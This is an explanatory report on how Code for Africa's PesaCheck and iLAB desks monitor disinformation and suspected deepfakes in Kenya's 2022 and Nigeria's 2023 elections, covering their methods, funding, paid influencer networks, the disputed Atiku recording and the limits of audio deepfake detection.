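# Code for Africa's monitoring of deepfakes and AI disinformation in African elections

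## Code for Africa and how it monitors an election

Code for Africa (CfA) is a non-profit network of data journalists, programmers and investigators with teams in more than twenty African countries. Justin Arenstein, a South African investigative journalist, founded it in 2012 and is its chief executive. The organisation builds public data portals, trains reporters and incubates projects such as a drone network and a set of air-quality sensors. Around elections, its staff look for hate speech, doctored images, fake accounts and, more recently, material made with generative AI, software that produces text, images, sound or video on request. They pass what they find to newsrooms, social media companies and sometimes the state.

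Published figures for CfA's size differ a little. CfA's *Empowering citizens through data-driven initiatives*, an undated self-description apparently from about 2023, gives 115 staff in 22 countries. *Justin Arenstein*, a profile from the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists (ICIJ), gives more than 100 full-time technologists in 21 countries.

### Who does what

PesaCheck, CfA's fact-checking desk, publishes verdicts on single claims, images, recordings and videos. Arenstein and the Kenyan journalist Catherine Gicheru set it up in 2016 to check what public figures said about public money in Kenya, Tanzania and Uganda (*pesa* is Swahili for money). iLAB, which CfA began to incubate in 2019, is a team of forensic investigators and data analysts who trace the networks behind false content. PesaCheck says its fact-checkers assess whether a claim is accurate, while iLAB works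 out who is making it go viral and how.

iLAB often passes its work to PesaCheck. Allan Cheboi, a former cybercrime investigator who led iLAB, described the process in DW Akademie's *Disinformation campaigns*, an interview from the year before Kenya's 2022 vote. The analysts ask whether an account is a bot (an automated account), whether other accounts coordinated to amplify the post, and who is behind it. They then give the analysis to PesaCheck and to verification desks in Kenyan newsrooms, which turn it into stories.

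The African Digital Democracy Observatory (ADDO) is a voluntary network of watchdog groups and researchers who study influence operations. *Transparency and trust* (Mwale, 2023) reports that CfA co-founded it in 2020 with the DT Institute and the Digital Forensic Research Lab of the Atlantic Council, a US think tank. ADDO also offers seed grants, at first for research on Ghana, Kenya, Nigeria and Senegal. It offers them because detailed evidence of active disinformation campaigns in Africa is scarce, according to its call for applicants in Civic Tech Field Guide's *African Digital Democracy Observatory Resident Fellows*.

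### Who pays

PesaCheck started with a seed grant from CfA's innovation fund. In the year to June 2019 it received $175,780, which paid for eleven people in three cities. PesaCheck's *Funding* lists its backers since its founding, including Google's Jigsaw unit, the Gates Foundation, German and French state programmes, UNESCO and the UN Development Programme. The International Fact-Checking Network, which accredits fact-checkers worldwide, reported that Poland's foreign ministry has paid for a further project with CfA as a partner.

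PesaCheck earns money from Meta, whose platforms CfA monitors. Meta pays it to check posts on Facebook and Instagram, and Meta's subsidiary WhatsApp covers the costs of a public tip-line. CfA ranks PesaCheck fourth among Meta's fact-checking partners worldwide and says its more than 2,000 debunks a year lead to labels on over 5 million posts. PesaCheck says its government and UN funders have no say over its editorial decisions, but it gives no such assurance about Meta.

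In January 2025 Meta announced that it would replace its fact-checking programme in the United States with notes written by users. TechCabal's *Meta’s fact-checking pivot may fuel disinformation and threaten hundreds of jobs* (2025) warned of the effects on African fact-checkers. Nyariki's *Africa’s fact-checkers push ahead as platforms pull back* (2025) reports that Meta and Google, both past sponsors, were absent from the field's African summit in Dakar that October. PesaCheck's Doreen Wainainah said there that the desk was still active in nearly 20 countries, and that African fact-checkers had always worked with less money than their colleagues in Europe and North America.

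### Deepfakes, cheap fakes and coordinated campaigns

A deepfake is audio, an image or video made with AI that makes a real person appear to say or do something they did not. An example would be a cloned voice of a candidate telling supporters to stay at home. A cheap fake deceives without AI, by editing, mislabelling or reusing real material. During Kenya's 2022 campaign, PesaCheck debunked a fake of this kind, an altered front page of the Nairobi newspaper *The Star* with a headline the paper had never run. Election observers sometimes say "shallow fake" instead. The National Democratic Institute's *Synthetic Voices, Real Voters*, a January 2026 guide for observers, uses that term and finds that the problems AI content raises are not markedly different from those raised by the older kind of fake.

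In a coordinated campaign, many accounts act together while posing as independent users. CfA found a small one in the Democratic Republic of Congo on 23 November 2023, a month before the country voted. Thirteen Facebook posts carried the same copied text, claiming that the provincial government of North Kivu had blocked donations from Moïse Katumbi, a presidential candidate, to displaced people. The posts drew 3,249 interactions. CfA established only that the text was copied, not whether the province had blocked the donations or whether anyone had used AI.

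The Congolese case comes from a guide for voters that three iLAB staff wrote in March 2024. Daily Maverick published it in South Africa as *Malicious actors*. The guide is the clearest public statement of what iLAB looks for.

### From watchlist to report

CfA has documented its routine most fully for Kenya in 2022, where it tracked hate speech for a UN-backed consortium. CfA first compiled a watchlist. Its slide deck *Online Election Monitoring in Kenya* (2022) lists 15,980 candidates and other entities in the race, of which 6,199 (38.79%) were on social media: 4,613 on Facebook, 1,146 on Twitter, 420 on Instagram and 20 on TikTok. Because the platform figures add up to 6,199, either the analysts listed each candidate under only one platform, or the total counts accounts and the share of candidates online was lower than 38.79%.

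The analysts then compiled a list of 169 words and phrases to flag posts on social media. They merged CfA's existing list of hate terms with that of the National Cohesion and Integration Commission, Kenya's state body against ethnic hate speech, and added terms they came across as they worked. The list would not flag a post that used none of these terms, such as a deepfake of a candidate withdrawing from the race, so the analysts would have to find it another way.

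One such route was an alert, sent to analysts by email or on Slack, a workplace chat service, when a post from a watchlisted account went viral. These alerts flag a doctored picture from a known politician much sooner than the same picture from a stranger. PesaCheck also collects requests from the public, and it has used commercial and platform tools that show what is spreading, such as Meltwater and Meta's CrowdTangle (which Meta shut down in August 2024).

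iLAB then asks whether the accounts behind a post are acting together. Timing is the plainest of the five signs in the March 2024 guide. On 17 January 2024 a Facebook page in Mali shared a broadcast about Russian cooperation with the Sahel states at 22:57:34, and six other pages published the same post at 22:57:40. Seven strangers do not do that by chance. One person running all seven pages could do it, and so could seven people with a shared scheduling tool; the timestamps cannot separate the two or put a name to anyone. (The post got 1,936 views, so this was no mass deception either.)

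The second sign is identical wording, as in the Katumbi posts. It is a little weaker because real supporters also copy and paste. For the third, the guide recommends checking whether an account's past posts are all about one cause. It cites two Facebook pages that regularly posted about Biafra, the secessionist cause in south-eastern Nigeria. In March 2023 the pages claimed that Peter Obi had really won the presidency, with a story about a "Google-backed" Russian hacker. The guide says sincere people can be single-minded too, but that accounts that never post about anything else are rare. An account's age, which the guide leaves out, would also help, because a page that has pushed one cause for years is less suspicious than one opened the week before the vote.

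The fourth sign, flags and political hashtags, is weak evidence by itself. The guide's example is #ZanuPfMustGo. Opposition parties in Zimbabwe used it openly against the ruling party, Zanu-PF, in 2023, and any genuine opponent of the party might have typed it. The last sign is impersonation. During Kenya's 2022 election, fake accounts posed as the chair of the electoral commission and other people, and many users thought the accounts were real.

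iLAB combines such evidence using what Cheboi (2023), in *Shadow Wars*, calls the ABC model, for actor, behaviour and content. An investigator asks who is posting and for whom, then how the accounts behave (whether they are automated, coordinated or paid), then what the material claims and whether it is true. Coordinated posting and fake content do not always occur together, since a hired network can spread a genuine video and one person can post a deepfake as a joke. Generative AI mostly affects content, though it can also produce fake accounts, so proof that a campaign was coordinated is not evidence that AI made any of its material.

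Content goes to PesaCheck, whose fact-checkers work in five steps: identify the claim, find data, authenticate the data, verify the claim, and publish. They check one claim at a time, use the original document where they can, and do not check opinions or predictions. Several editors review each check before it is published with one of eight labels: False, Satire, Partly False, False Headline, Missing Context, Hoax, Not Eligible or Inconclusive. The editors' checklist includes the category of deception, but no label means "made with AI", so anyone who wants to count AI fakes has to read the checks one by one.

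The last step is to report the case to someone who can act on it. In Kenya, CfA got faster responses from the platforms by using their support portals for partners, and the consortium passed some cases to the authorities. *End Term Evaluation Report for the Project on Enhancing Early Warning* (Kabongah, 2023), an evaluation for the UN, found that the project shared over 300 fact-checks with the technology companies and that Facebook labelled more than 550,000 posts as misleading as a result, or about 1,800 posts per fact-check. Counting claims can therefore give a very different picture of an election from counting posts, because one popular fake can appear in more posts than hundreds of obscure ones combined.

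### What the procedure misses

After Kenya's vote, Cheboi told an audience that his team had identified much less toxic content on Facebook and Twitter than was actually there, and those are the platforms that analysts can search best.

In CfA's *iLAB's fight against disinfo in the era of new technologies* (2022), Cheboi named WhatsApp as the network that disinformation affects most, and said that closed groups (groups on WhatsApp, Telegram and similar apps whose messages outsiders cannot search) were "extremely difficult" to monitor. iLAB did follow some Kenyan groups from the inside. They averaged about 1,000 messages each per fortnight, and some reached 15,000 during the most heated debates. But analysts see only the groups they have joined, and even there they can rarely tell where a forwarded clip began. PesaCheck also receives messages through a tip-line, which runs in several languages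 on software from the non-profit Meedan, according to Meedan's *Fact-checking / Network / Multi-language tiplines and media literacy*. The tip-line depends on somebody doubting a message enough to send it in, so it misses any fake that convinces everyone in a group.

Language is the next gap. The Kenyan system tracked posts in English, Swahili and Sheng, the street language of young Kenyans, according to UN News' *Tackling fake news in Kenya*. Kenya has dozens of other languages, including Kikuyu, Luo and Kalenjin, and people tend to write ethnic incitement in their own language. Coverage may be thinner in other countries. PesaCheck lists 13 countries where its fact-checkers live, but it also claims full-time researchers in 18, so the list may be old. The list doesn't include Nigeria or the Democratic Republic of Congo, although CfA monitored the 2023 elections in both. The National Democratic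 Institute advises observers to have staff for every relevant language, which is sound advice but expensive to follow in Nigeria.

Audio is also hard to monitor. Keyword searches can't find what is said in a voice note until somebody transcribes it. Even after a recording reaches an analyst, detecting a deepfake can take time, according to the same observers' guide, and detection services often charge subscriptions that small groups can barely afford. This makes detection poorly suited to the last days of a campaign, when a suspect recording such as the one that circulated in Nigeria in 2023 has its effect. These limits matter for any estimate of AI's role, because a cloned voice in a WhatsApp group is hard to monitor both because it is audio and because it is shared on WhatsApp.

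Analysts also cannot reach some public posts. Cheboi complained in 2022 that commercial monitoring tools served marketing and public relations, not research on disinformation. At the time, TikTok had yet to release a public interface for its data, though it told the Kenyan consortium that it intended to share one. When a platform has no search function, analysts have to scroll through posts.

### Why a count of AI fakes can mislead

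These gaps lower the totals and can also distort the share of false content that is AI-made, which is the figure most people want. Suppose, with invented numbers, that monitors flag 100 false items in an election and find that 10 of them, or 10%, are AI-made. If the monitors caught only a quarter of the AI items, because many are voice notes in closed groups, and half of everything else, then 40 AI items and 180 others were in circulation. The true share would be 40 in 220, or 18%.

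The error depends on the ratio between the two catch rates. Monitors who missed nine items in ten would still get the share of AI items right if they missed both kinds equally often. In the example, they are half as likely to find an AI item as any other item, so the true ratio of AI to other items (40 to 180) is double the one they counted (10 to 90).

Monitors can instead overestimate AI's share if they search for AI fakes in particular, as they might after a year of headlines about deepfakes. If they find three quarters of the AI items among the same 220 but only a quarter of the rest, they will flag 30 AI items and 45 others, and report that AI made 40% of what they found.

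| Invented figures | AI-made | Other | AI share |
|---|---|---|---|
| In circulation | 40 | 180 | 18% |
| General monitoring finds | 10 | 90 | 10% |
| A search for AI fakes finds | 30 | 45 | 40% |

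## Kenya's 2022 election: hired influencers and edited images

Kenya voted on 9 August 2022. The main candidates for president were William Ruto, the deputy president, and Raila Odinga, a veteran politician endorsed by the outgoing president, Uhuru Kenyatta. Ruto won narrowly, and the Supreme Court upheld the result in September. Election violence had killed more than 1,100 Kenyans after the disputed vote of 2007 and dozens more in 2017, so in 2022 CfA monitored mainly for hate speech and incitement, and secondarily for fakes.

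### The MAPEMA consortium

CfA led a consortium called MAPEMA ("early" in Swahili). Its partners were Shujaaz, a youth media company known for its comics, and AIfluence, a firm that organises influencers for marketing campaigns. CfA found and analysed toxic posts, and the partners put out messages calling for peace. Shujaaz distributed a million comics about the election.

MAPEMA was part of a larger project described in UNDP's *PBF Project Progress Report* (2023). The UN Peacebuilding Fund gave $1 million and Germany added about $563,000. The project also paid for surveys in seven counties, monitors on the ground and grants to local peace groups, all of which may have helped keep the election calm.

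The consortium worked for the National Cohesion and Integration Commission (NCIC), the state body that combats ethnic hate speech. According to Kabongah, the NCIC had no forensic tools for social media and too few staff trained to monitor it. CfA held 11 training sessions for the commission and had analysts in its offices on 16 days. The project also sent MAPEMA's reports to a government task force on elections and to Meta, TikTok and Twitter.

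### What CfA counted

In its closing slides, Code for Africa reports 893 cases of hate speech and incitement between 31 May and 20 October 2022, along with 301 PesaCheck fact-checks. Analysts worked from the list of 169 hate terms and the watchlist of 15,980 candidates and other entities. Only 20 of the watchlist's entries were on TikTok, so alerts based on the watchlist would have caught little on that platform.

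Other counts differ. In January 2023 Cheboi reported 812 cases and described them as the ones the NCIC had validated. If the commission reviewed all 893, it accepted 91% of them. CfA has not explained what happened to the other 81. Kabongah reports "over 800" cases by September 2022, which is consistent with a count that was still growing. Kabongah and UNDP also give a figure of "over 900", but for a broader category that includes misinformation and disinformation.

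According to Kabongah's breakdown of the September total, about 240 of the 800-odd cases were misinformation or disinformation, so roughly 70% of what CfA flagged was not false content. The project had forwarded 126 cases to other organisations, and the NCIC and the public prosecutor were investigating 60. These figures are hard to reconcile with Kabongah's statement elsewhere that the platforms and other agencies eventually took down all 800.

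The evaluation rates these results as better than the previous record of 106 reported cases and 12 prosecutions in 2017. The comparison is generous, because analysts who search for cases will find more than the public would report, and Kabongah gives no number of prosecutions for 2022.

### How the campaigns worked

Cheboi's presentation is CfA's fullest list of tactics. It includes "keyboard warriors", professionals who run political campaigns through their own networks of sock puppets (accounts under invented identities). They reuse the same network for different clients, which according to Cheboi makes the network harder for automated tools to track. For example, an account that advertised phones in May and attacked a candidate in July would have a mixed history, like an ordinary user's. But sock puppets tend to post in bulk every day, often memes and sarcasm. Some attacked the courts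 as well as the candidates.

Much of this effort went into making hashtags trend. If enough accounts post the same hashtag in a short time, Twitter lists it as a trending topic and shows it to people who follow none of those accounts. Global Voices' *How to use social media to win an election* quotes the Kenyan blogger Cyprian Nyakundi as saying that 20 accounts posting for two hours used to be enough, but it now takes more than 30 accounts and 1,600 posts. Campaigners also attached candidates' names or popular hashtags to unrelated posts so that people following a real conversation would see and spread them.

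iLAB caught one such campaign shortly before the vote. As BBC's *Kenya election* reports, it found that a core of new and apparently fake accounts had promoted #RutoMalizaUfungwe, which became the top trend on Twitter. The hashtag tells Ruto to finish his term and go to jail. Many of the posts brought up the violence of 2007, and some contained hate speech. iLAB did not name anyone who had paid for it.

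Bots drowned out moderate voices and boosted extreme ones. Cheboi adds that they made genuine but divisive conversations trend, so a trend with bots in it may still involve real people arguing.

Some pages posed as news outlets, such as Citizen TV, and presented propaganda or conspiracy theories as articles. Many wanted advertising money and had found that inflammatory stories attracted readers.

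False tallies spread after the polls closed. CfA's fact-checkers could not debunk them, presumably because there was no official total to check them against. The electoral commission had put more than 46,000 result forms online, and newsrooms that added them up showed different candidates in the lead. Cheboi says Twitter and TikTok slowed the spread of the false tallies by labelling them.

*Opaque and Overstretched, Part II*, Madung's review for the Mozilla Foundation, was more critical of the platforms. Twitter and TikTok labelled some posts with premature claims but not others, even when the posts made the same claim, and Facebook had hardly any visible labels. In one unlabelled Facebook broadcast, which drew over 370,000 views, Ruto's strategist Dennis Itumbi declared Ruto the winner. Madung also found seven Facebook ads with premature results, and political ads that ran during the legal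 campaign silence before voting. Meta replied that it had prepared for a year and that its public ad library has no equivalent for television or radio. It did not explain why it had accepted the ads.

The remaining tactics on Cheboi's list are visual. Satirical animations and GIFs evaded the platforms' detection software better than other posts, and people liked to forward them on WhatsApp and Telegram, where analysts could rarely track them. Photoshopped images of violence were meant to stir up ethnic or religious anger, especially among rural voters and people who read little. Other doctored pictures linked Wafula Chebukati, the chair of the electoral commission, to Ruto's party.

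### A baseline for later elections

The list does not include AI-made media, and Cheboi mentions AI only as a tool for detecting bad content. Image generators were only starting to open to the public in the summer of 2022, and ChatGPT came out on 30 November, almost four months after the vote.

Cases from other fact-checkers during the campaign were equally low-tech. *Disinformation and misinformation during Kenya's 2022 election* (Agbele, 2023) describes a 2017 photograph of Odinga with medical staff that people shared in June 2022 as proof that he had collapsed at home. Another post claimed that a man with welts on his back was a thug paid to disrupt an opposition rally, but a reverse image search traced the picture to South Africa. In Poynter (2022), the editor of the fact-checking group Africa Check recalled manipulated front pages and fabricated screenshots of television broadcasts.

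Kenya's 2022 election provides a baseline for elections in which hired networks are busy but generative AI is not yet in common use. It already had fake front pages, paid hashtags and invented results, so finding them again in a later election is no sign of AI's influence. Better evidence would be something Kenyans could not easily do in 2022. Cheboi notes that making the violent images took fairly complex editing software and some design skill, which an image generator makes unnecessary. By December 2024, DFRLab's *AI tools used in Kenya to discredit protesters and allege Russian connections* (2024) had found seemingly paid Kenyan accounts posting pictures that appeared to be AI-generated.

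The 2022 record is a baseline for methods only. CfA published no count of fakes by type, so later numbers of doctored images or edited audio can't be compared with a 2022 figure. The closest available figure to a rate comes from a separate project, cited by Agbele, that used an AI tool to track posts. On average, 15% of the posts it tracked each week contained some false information, rising to 20% in the first week of September, when the Supreme Court ruled. Those percentages depend heavily on which posts the tool tracked.

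### The market for influence

Influencers talked to reporters quite freely, though often under false names. Ian James Mwai, a 23-year-old with a team of 70, told the news agency AFP that nobody could control what so many teams put online, but would not name the client (Malay Mail, 2022). Politicians paid influencers partly so that they could deny responsibility for the posts. Owners of large Facebook pages also rented them out, and a source told Global Voices that candidates bought whole Facebook groups so that only positive posts about them would appear.

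AFP's fact-checkers later interviewed bloggers from both camps for an investigation that EMEA Tribune republished as *‘Hashtags for hire’*. "Joab", who worked for Odinga, described circulating fake newspaper covers and setting up profiles with women's names and pictures of celebrities. He said Ruto's bloggers used fake covers too. Two of the Kenyan bloggers had signed contracts and nondisclosure agreements without a chance to read them. Bansal (2024) writes in *ICFJ-Backed Journalist Uncovers Disinformation Networks in Kenyan and Nigerian Elections* that someone allegedly tapped the phone of the reporter, James Okong'o.

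*A question of influence*, by Allen, le Roux and Beti, is the broadest study and comes from the Institute for Security Studies, an African think tank. It examines over eight million Facebook and Twitter documents. Allen's summary for the institute, *Africa, beware the dangers that digital influence poses for elections*, reports that both campaigns used bots and that influencers hired university students to spread their messages. Many of the influencers normally promoted consumer products and switched to politics for the election season.

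| Work | Price | Source |
|---|---|---|
| A few hours or one campaign, small influencer | 1,000 shillings (about $7) | BBC, Global Voices |
| A month of such campaigns near the vote | About 50,000 shillings | Global Voices |
| A month as a candidate's blogger | $970 to $2,000 | EMEA Tribune |
| A trending hashtag for a day | From 50,000 shillings ($430) | Malay Mail |
| A tweet by a top influencer | $1,000 to $2,000 | Institute for Security Studies |
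| A month's jobs for a leading strategist, shared with a team | 5 million shillings (£35,000) | BBC |

The reported pay for influencers at the bottom is fairly reliable, because different people gave the same figure to different reporters. The fees reported at the top are less reliable, since the people quoting them may want to sound expensive. If those fees are roughly right, the organisers keep most of the money. Global Voices cites an investigation in which one influencer typically ran at least ten accounts, so the 30 accounts behind a trend could belong to three people. Paying them 1,000 shillings each would take 3,000 shillings out of a fee of at least 50,000.

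Allen describes the trade as largely homegrown. Cheboi told Global Voices that Kenyans had learned it from Cambridge Analytica, the British firm that worked on Kenyatta's earlier campaigns, and had decided to earn the money themselves. Foreign groups were probably involved too. OCCRP's *Hacks, Bots and Blackmail* found that Team Jorge, a secretive group that includes people with a background in Israeli security services, appears to have meddled in the 2022 race.

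No one knows whether any of it changed votes. "Jim", a student who posted for Ruto and now works at State House, thinks it made up for Odinga getting far more coverage from newspapers and broadcasters. But Odinga's side was buying the same services. Another influencer told the BBC that everyone on Twitter knows when a political hashtag is paid for, which should weaken the effect, at least there.

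### Did MAPEMA help to keep the peace?

There was no widespread violence, and Kabongah gives the project part of the credit because everyone consulted saw a link between the project and the peaceful transfer of power. Most of those people, however, were the project's staff, partners or beneficiaries. The online survey went to influencers, campaigners and researchers who had worked for the project. Its percentages are consistent with 66 respondents, all of whom seem to have said that the project reduced violence at least moderately. Kabongah concedes that the views of partners and beneficiaries may not match those of the wider public.

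MAPEMA monitored social media for the whole country, so its effect can't be tested by comparing places with and without the project. Others may also have helped prevent conflict. Search for Common Ground's *Social Media Listening Analysis* (2022) covers a separate monitoring effort in six counties, mostly on the coast, from July to September. Odinga took the dispute to the Supreme Court, and Agbele credits the judges with averting conflict.

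Cheboi reports that hate speech fell markedly after the result came out. MAPEMA's work may have contributed, but so may the end of paid campaign work, since Joab lost the job as soon as the commission declared Ruto the winner. The evidence is better for narrower effects. Kabongah reports that Twitter deleted inciting videos after the project met with the company, and faster removal of such videos is useful even without proof that it prevented a riot.

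### Working with the state and with influencers

CfA was handing cases to a state commission while the president and the deputy president were on opposite sides of the election. A government could misuse a file of offensive posts against its critics, though no outsider seems to have objected publicly. Build Up's *Kenya* (2022) explains that under Kenyan law, hate speech must threaten, abuse or insult people over their ethnicity, and the speaker must intend to stir up ethnic hatred. A keyword list cannot detect that intent. WeeTracker's *How Kenya Plans To Spend Millions To Shape Your Social Media Feed* reports that Amnesty International found in 2025 that the state had paid bloggers to drown out protest hashtags, which makes the risk of misuse more serious.

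The counterargument is that somebody has to enforce the law, and the NCIC has the mandate. Its staff validated cases, so a keyword match did not lead straight to an investigation. Kabongah wanted more state bodies involved, including the Communications Authority. The complaint recorded in the evaluation is about grants. Some groups in Mombasa resented having to get their UN money through the NCIC, which they found slow and bureaucratic.

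MAPEMA also hired influencers. CfA argued that people trust those closest to them, so small local accounts would spread corrections further than an official page could. It is unclear how many influencers took part. CfA's slides give both "over 3,000" and "over 200", while Kabongah gives 60 in one place, against a target of 100, and over 200 in another. AIfluence reported reaching 8.5 million people, of whom 459,000 engaged with the posts, but neither number measures whether anyone changed their mind.

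Kabongah found that some of the public grew tired of the peace messages after the vote, which the project had not fully anticipated. Some of the influencers were also partisans, and when the commission announced the result, they dropped the peace campaign and began to demand justice.

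## Nigeria and DR Congo in 2023: a suspected voice clone and paid influencers

Nigerians elected a president on 25 February 2023 and state governors three weeks later. Bola Tinubu of the ruling All Progressives Congress (APC) beat Atiku Abubakar of the People's Democratic Party (PDP) and Peter Obi of the Labour Party. The race was close, with each of the three leading in 12 states. Both losing parties said the APC had rigged the vote.

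### What CfA found in Nigeria

CfA published far less on this election than on Kenya's. Its one specific finding is the hoax about a Russian hacker who had supposedly uncovered an Obi victory. The iLAB guide in Daily Maverick dates the posts to 11 March and names the Facebook pages as Igbo Times Magazine and Express. The Centre for Democracy and Development (CDD), a think tank that ran a fact-checking "war room" for the election, had already noticed a website called Igbo Times Magazine. CDD's *Nigeria 2023 Decides* lists the site among several that appeared in late 2022 to push falsehoods about the vote. Africa Check debunked a similar story, according to Legit.ng's *"Russian Boy" Hacked INEC's Website, Released 'Authentic' 2023 Election Results?*. CfA does not mention AI in connection with the hoax.

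PesaCheck seems to have published no verdicts on the election. Nigerian organisations did that work, about 20 of them through a joint coalition.

The African Academy for Open Source Investigations, part of an initiative by CfA and the International Center for Journalists, mentored journalists at two Nigerian outlets, HumAngle and TheCable, but the findings are the outlets' own.

HumAngle's *Nigeria's 2023 Elections And The Undercurrents Of Coordinated Internet Campaigns* (2023) traced invented results for four areas of Lagos to one tweet on election night. The tweet gave the APC 144,247 votes and Labour 84,717, but the official count gave the APC 123,441 and Labour 192,541. Within three hours 37 other accounts had copied the tweet, and the APC's campaign council posted it too. HumAngle puts the combined reach at 22.8 million, which must count many people more than once, since Nigeria had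 only about 32 million social media users on all platforms. Labour's supporters did the same on 6 March, when 268 tweets claimed that the party had led in 19 states.

Automation alone achieved little. One apparent bot posted the same tweet for a candidate for governor in Akwa Ibom every five minutes for almost two days. Its 505 tweets reached about 46,500 people in total, and the candidate came third.

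In *How disinformation was used to promote political candidates in 2023 elections*, Olafusi (2023) of TheCable traced an invented quotation in which a rival candidate, Omoyele Sowore, praised Obi's humility. Nine accounts posted it and 1,443 retweeted it. Neither investigation mentions generative AI, and everything they describe could have been done by copying and pasting.

### The Atiku recording

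On 24 February, the day before the vote, a recording of three voices discussing how to rig the election spread on Twitter and WhatsApp. The voices sounded like Atiku, his running mate Ifeanyi Okowa, and Aminu Tambuwal, the governor of Sokoto state, who directed Atiku's campaign. The voice resembling Atiku's proposed finding "any technology" that would make sure he won. Supporters of other parties posted the recording under headings such as "EXPOSED!!!" and asked people to share it.

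Phrank Shaibu, an aide to Atiku, said opponents had used AI to make the recording, according to Prime Business Africa's *How Deepfake Audio-visuals Were Used To Shape Political Narratives* (2023). Ndubuisi Ekekwe, a technology expert in Lagos, told Leadership (2023) that someone had cloned Atiku's voice. The newspaper refers to "irregularities" in the recording but reports no test. It names Respeecher and Resemble.ai only as examples of cloning services then on the market.

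The fact-checkers who examined the recording described spliced audio rather than a voice clone, which would make it a cheap fake. Shibayan (2023), in *Viral audio of Atiku, Tambuwal and Okowa plotting to rig election*, found that someone had cut up old speeches and joined the pieces. The conversation was incoherent, with odd pauses and changes in the background noise. CDD (2023) likewise found an "amalgam" of different audio files. Shibayan does call the recording a deepfake, but under a dictionary definition that covers any convincing manipulation.

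Both fact-checks also relied on a program called Deepware. CDD reported a reading of "97% fake", and Shibayan wrote that the recording was over 90% manipulated. A detector's score is normally the program's confidence that a recording is fake, so 97% would not mean that 97% of the recording was false. CDD describes Deepware as a tool for detecting deepfake videos, or fake visual and audio content more broadly, and neither CDD nor Shibayan reports how accurate it is on audio alone.

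Shibayan found that the voice saying the word "rig" belonged to none of the three men, which doesn't fit simple splicing. The forger may have taken the word from another speaker, recorded an impersonator or generated it. Neither fact-check identifies the speeches the other pieces came from, although finding them would have settled most of the matter.

In another case, CDD did find the original. In March a WhatsApp video combined the Atiku recording with footage of a supporter apparently telling Obi "we will rig this election for you". CDD traced the footage to a meeting in Toronto in August 2022, where the man had said "win", not "rig". Anyone can compare the two versions without relying on a detector.

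### Why a phone clip is hard to test

A voice-cloning program learns from recordings how a person sounds, then generates speech in that voice from whatever text the user types, so there is no original recording of the fake speech to find. Presidential candidates are easy targets because hours of their speeches are online.

Detectors look for small traces that voice-cloning software leaves, such as faint high-pitched noise, pitch that moves too smoothly or missing breaths. Leadership's article suggests examining the waveform and frequencies for these traces. This works best on the forger's original file, but fact-checkers usually get a copy that has been through a messaging app.

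Apps shrink voice notes by discarding detail that listeners are unlikely to notice, including some of the traces of cloning. A digital recording can hold frequencies only up to half its sampling rate. If an app samples sound 16,000 times a second, everything above 8,000 hertz is lost, along with any traces of cloning in that range. Posting the clip on Twitter compresses it again. Playing it on one phone and recording it with another adds room noise and creates a new file with no information about the device that made the original.

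Compression also leaves marks that a detector may mistake for signs of cloning. Detectors can also misjudge accents and languages that were rare in their training material. Suppose, hypothetically, that a tool flags 90% of cloned recordings but also 20% of all others, and that 10 of 100 suspicious clips are clones. It will flag 9 clones and 18 other clips, so only a third of the flagged clips will be clones.

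Nobody has established that AI made any part of the Atiku recording. There is fairly good evidence that it was fake, and somewhat better evidence for editing than for cloning. A forger could also have cloned a few sentences and pasted them between real ones, which might produce the same pauses and changes in noise.

A second recording caused a longer argument. In April the newspaper People's Gazette published what it said was a phone call in which Obi asked Bishop Oyedepo, a famous pastor, to win him Christian votes. Obi called it fake, his party called it a deepfake, and the newspaper stood by it. According to Prime Business Africa, a group called Democracy Watchman used video-editing software to find four joined clips in the call, then ran it through an open-source detector and concluded that AI had generated it. Joined clips would suggest editing rather than AI generation, so the second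 result doesn't confirm the first.

### Fake endorsements and edited videos

More likely deepfakes are the videos in which Hollywood actors, Elon Musk and Donald Trump appear to endorse Obi. The Nigerian journalist Hannah Ajakaiye, who founded the fact-checking project FactsMatterNG, calls them deepfakes in an interview with the Institute for Security and Technology, a US think tank (IST's *Hannah Ajakaiye on manipulated media in the 2023 Nigerian presidential elections* (2024)). Africa in Fact's *Countering fake news and disinformation is complicated, the solution elusive* also attributes them to AI. Neither source describes testing the videos. Ajakaiye thinks Obi's fans made them, because the quality was too poor for a campaign's work.

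Other celebrity endorsements were made up in ways that required no AI. Daily Trust describes a fabricated quotation in which Will Smith called Obi the best candidate "to even rule America", and a false report that Tom Hanks had endorsed him.

Ajakaiye classifies a video of Tinubu at Chatham House, the London think tank, as a cheap fake. It showed him facing criticism for an incoherent answer, and Ajakaiye says Reuters debunked it. TheCable found more fakes of this kind before the vote, again with mentoring from the academy.

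| Item | How someone made it | Kind |
|---|---|---|
| Atiku, Okowa and Tambuwal "plotting" | Joined clips (Shibayan, CDD) or cloned voices (Ekekwe, Atiku's aide) | Unsettled, more likely a cheap fake |
| Musk, Trump and Hollywood actors endorsing Obi | AI video (IST, Africa in Fact) | Deepfake, though without a published test |
| Tinubu at Chatham House | Conventional editing (IST) | Cheap fake |
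| Obi claiming to have lifted 439 million people out of poverty | Cut from a remark about China (TheCable) | Cheap fake |
| Tinubu visiting Joe Biden at the White House | Photoshopped picture (TheCable) | Cheap fake |

Politicians could also disown genuine material by calling it a deepfake, a benefit known as the liar's dividend. Ajakaiye says Tinubu's media team claimed that a real video of Tinubu stumbling over his words at a town hall meeting was manipulated. Ajakaiye also counts Obi's denial of the Oyedepo call as an example, but that assumes the call was genuine.

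### What the parties paid

Nigerian parties hired influencers much as Kenyan candidates did. "Godiya", a politician who spoke anonymously for the BBC's *Nigeria elections 2023*, said the party had paid one influencer up to 20 million naira ($45,000) "for delivering a result". Other influencers preferred gifts or a government job. Staff in party "situation rooms" tracked how well each false story was doing. One influencer with almost 150,000 Facebook followers told the BBC he planted invented stories through smaller influencers he hired.

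Much of the material consisted of old photographs. Godiya described passing off 1990s pictures from East African war zones as evidence of ethnic killings in Nigeria. Influencers also shared a photograph of Tinubu's running mate, Kashim Shettima, with supposed members of the militant group Boko Haram. The men were nomadic herders whose children he had enrolled in school.

Ordinary pay was much lower than 20 million naira. CDD reports that some influencers earned 50,000 to 120,000 naira a month, while senior ones, who might belong to 2,000 or 3,000 WhatsApp groups, earned 200,000 to 500,000 ($445 to $1,110). The lowest paid got 5,000 naira or phone credit per job. TechCabal's *From hashtags to ballots* (2023) gives 25,000 to 50,000 naira for a tweet and a million or more for a post by a leading Facebook or Instagram blogger.

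The BBC's figure is therefore 40 months' pay at CDD's top rate. It is also about 70% of what the parties spent on Meta's political ads between January and mid-March, which TechCabal put at 28.8 million naira. The figure could be right for a celebrity or someone with a team to pay, but its only source is one anonymous politician, and payments in this trade are mostly made in cash to avoid a paper trail. The main parties did not answer the BBC's questions.

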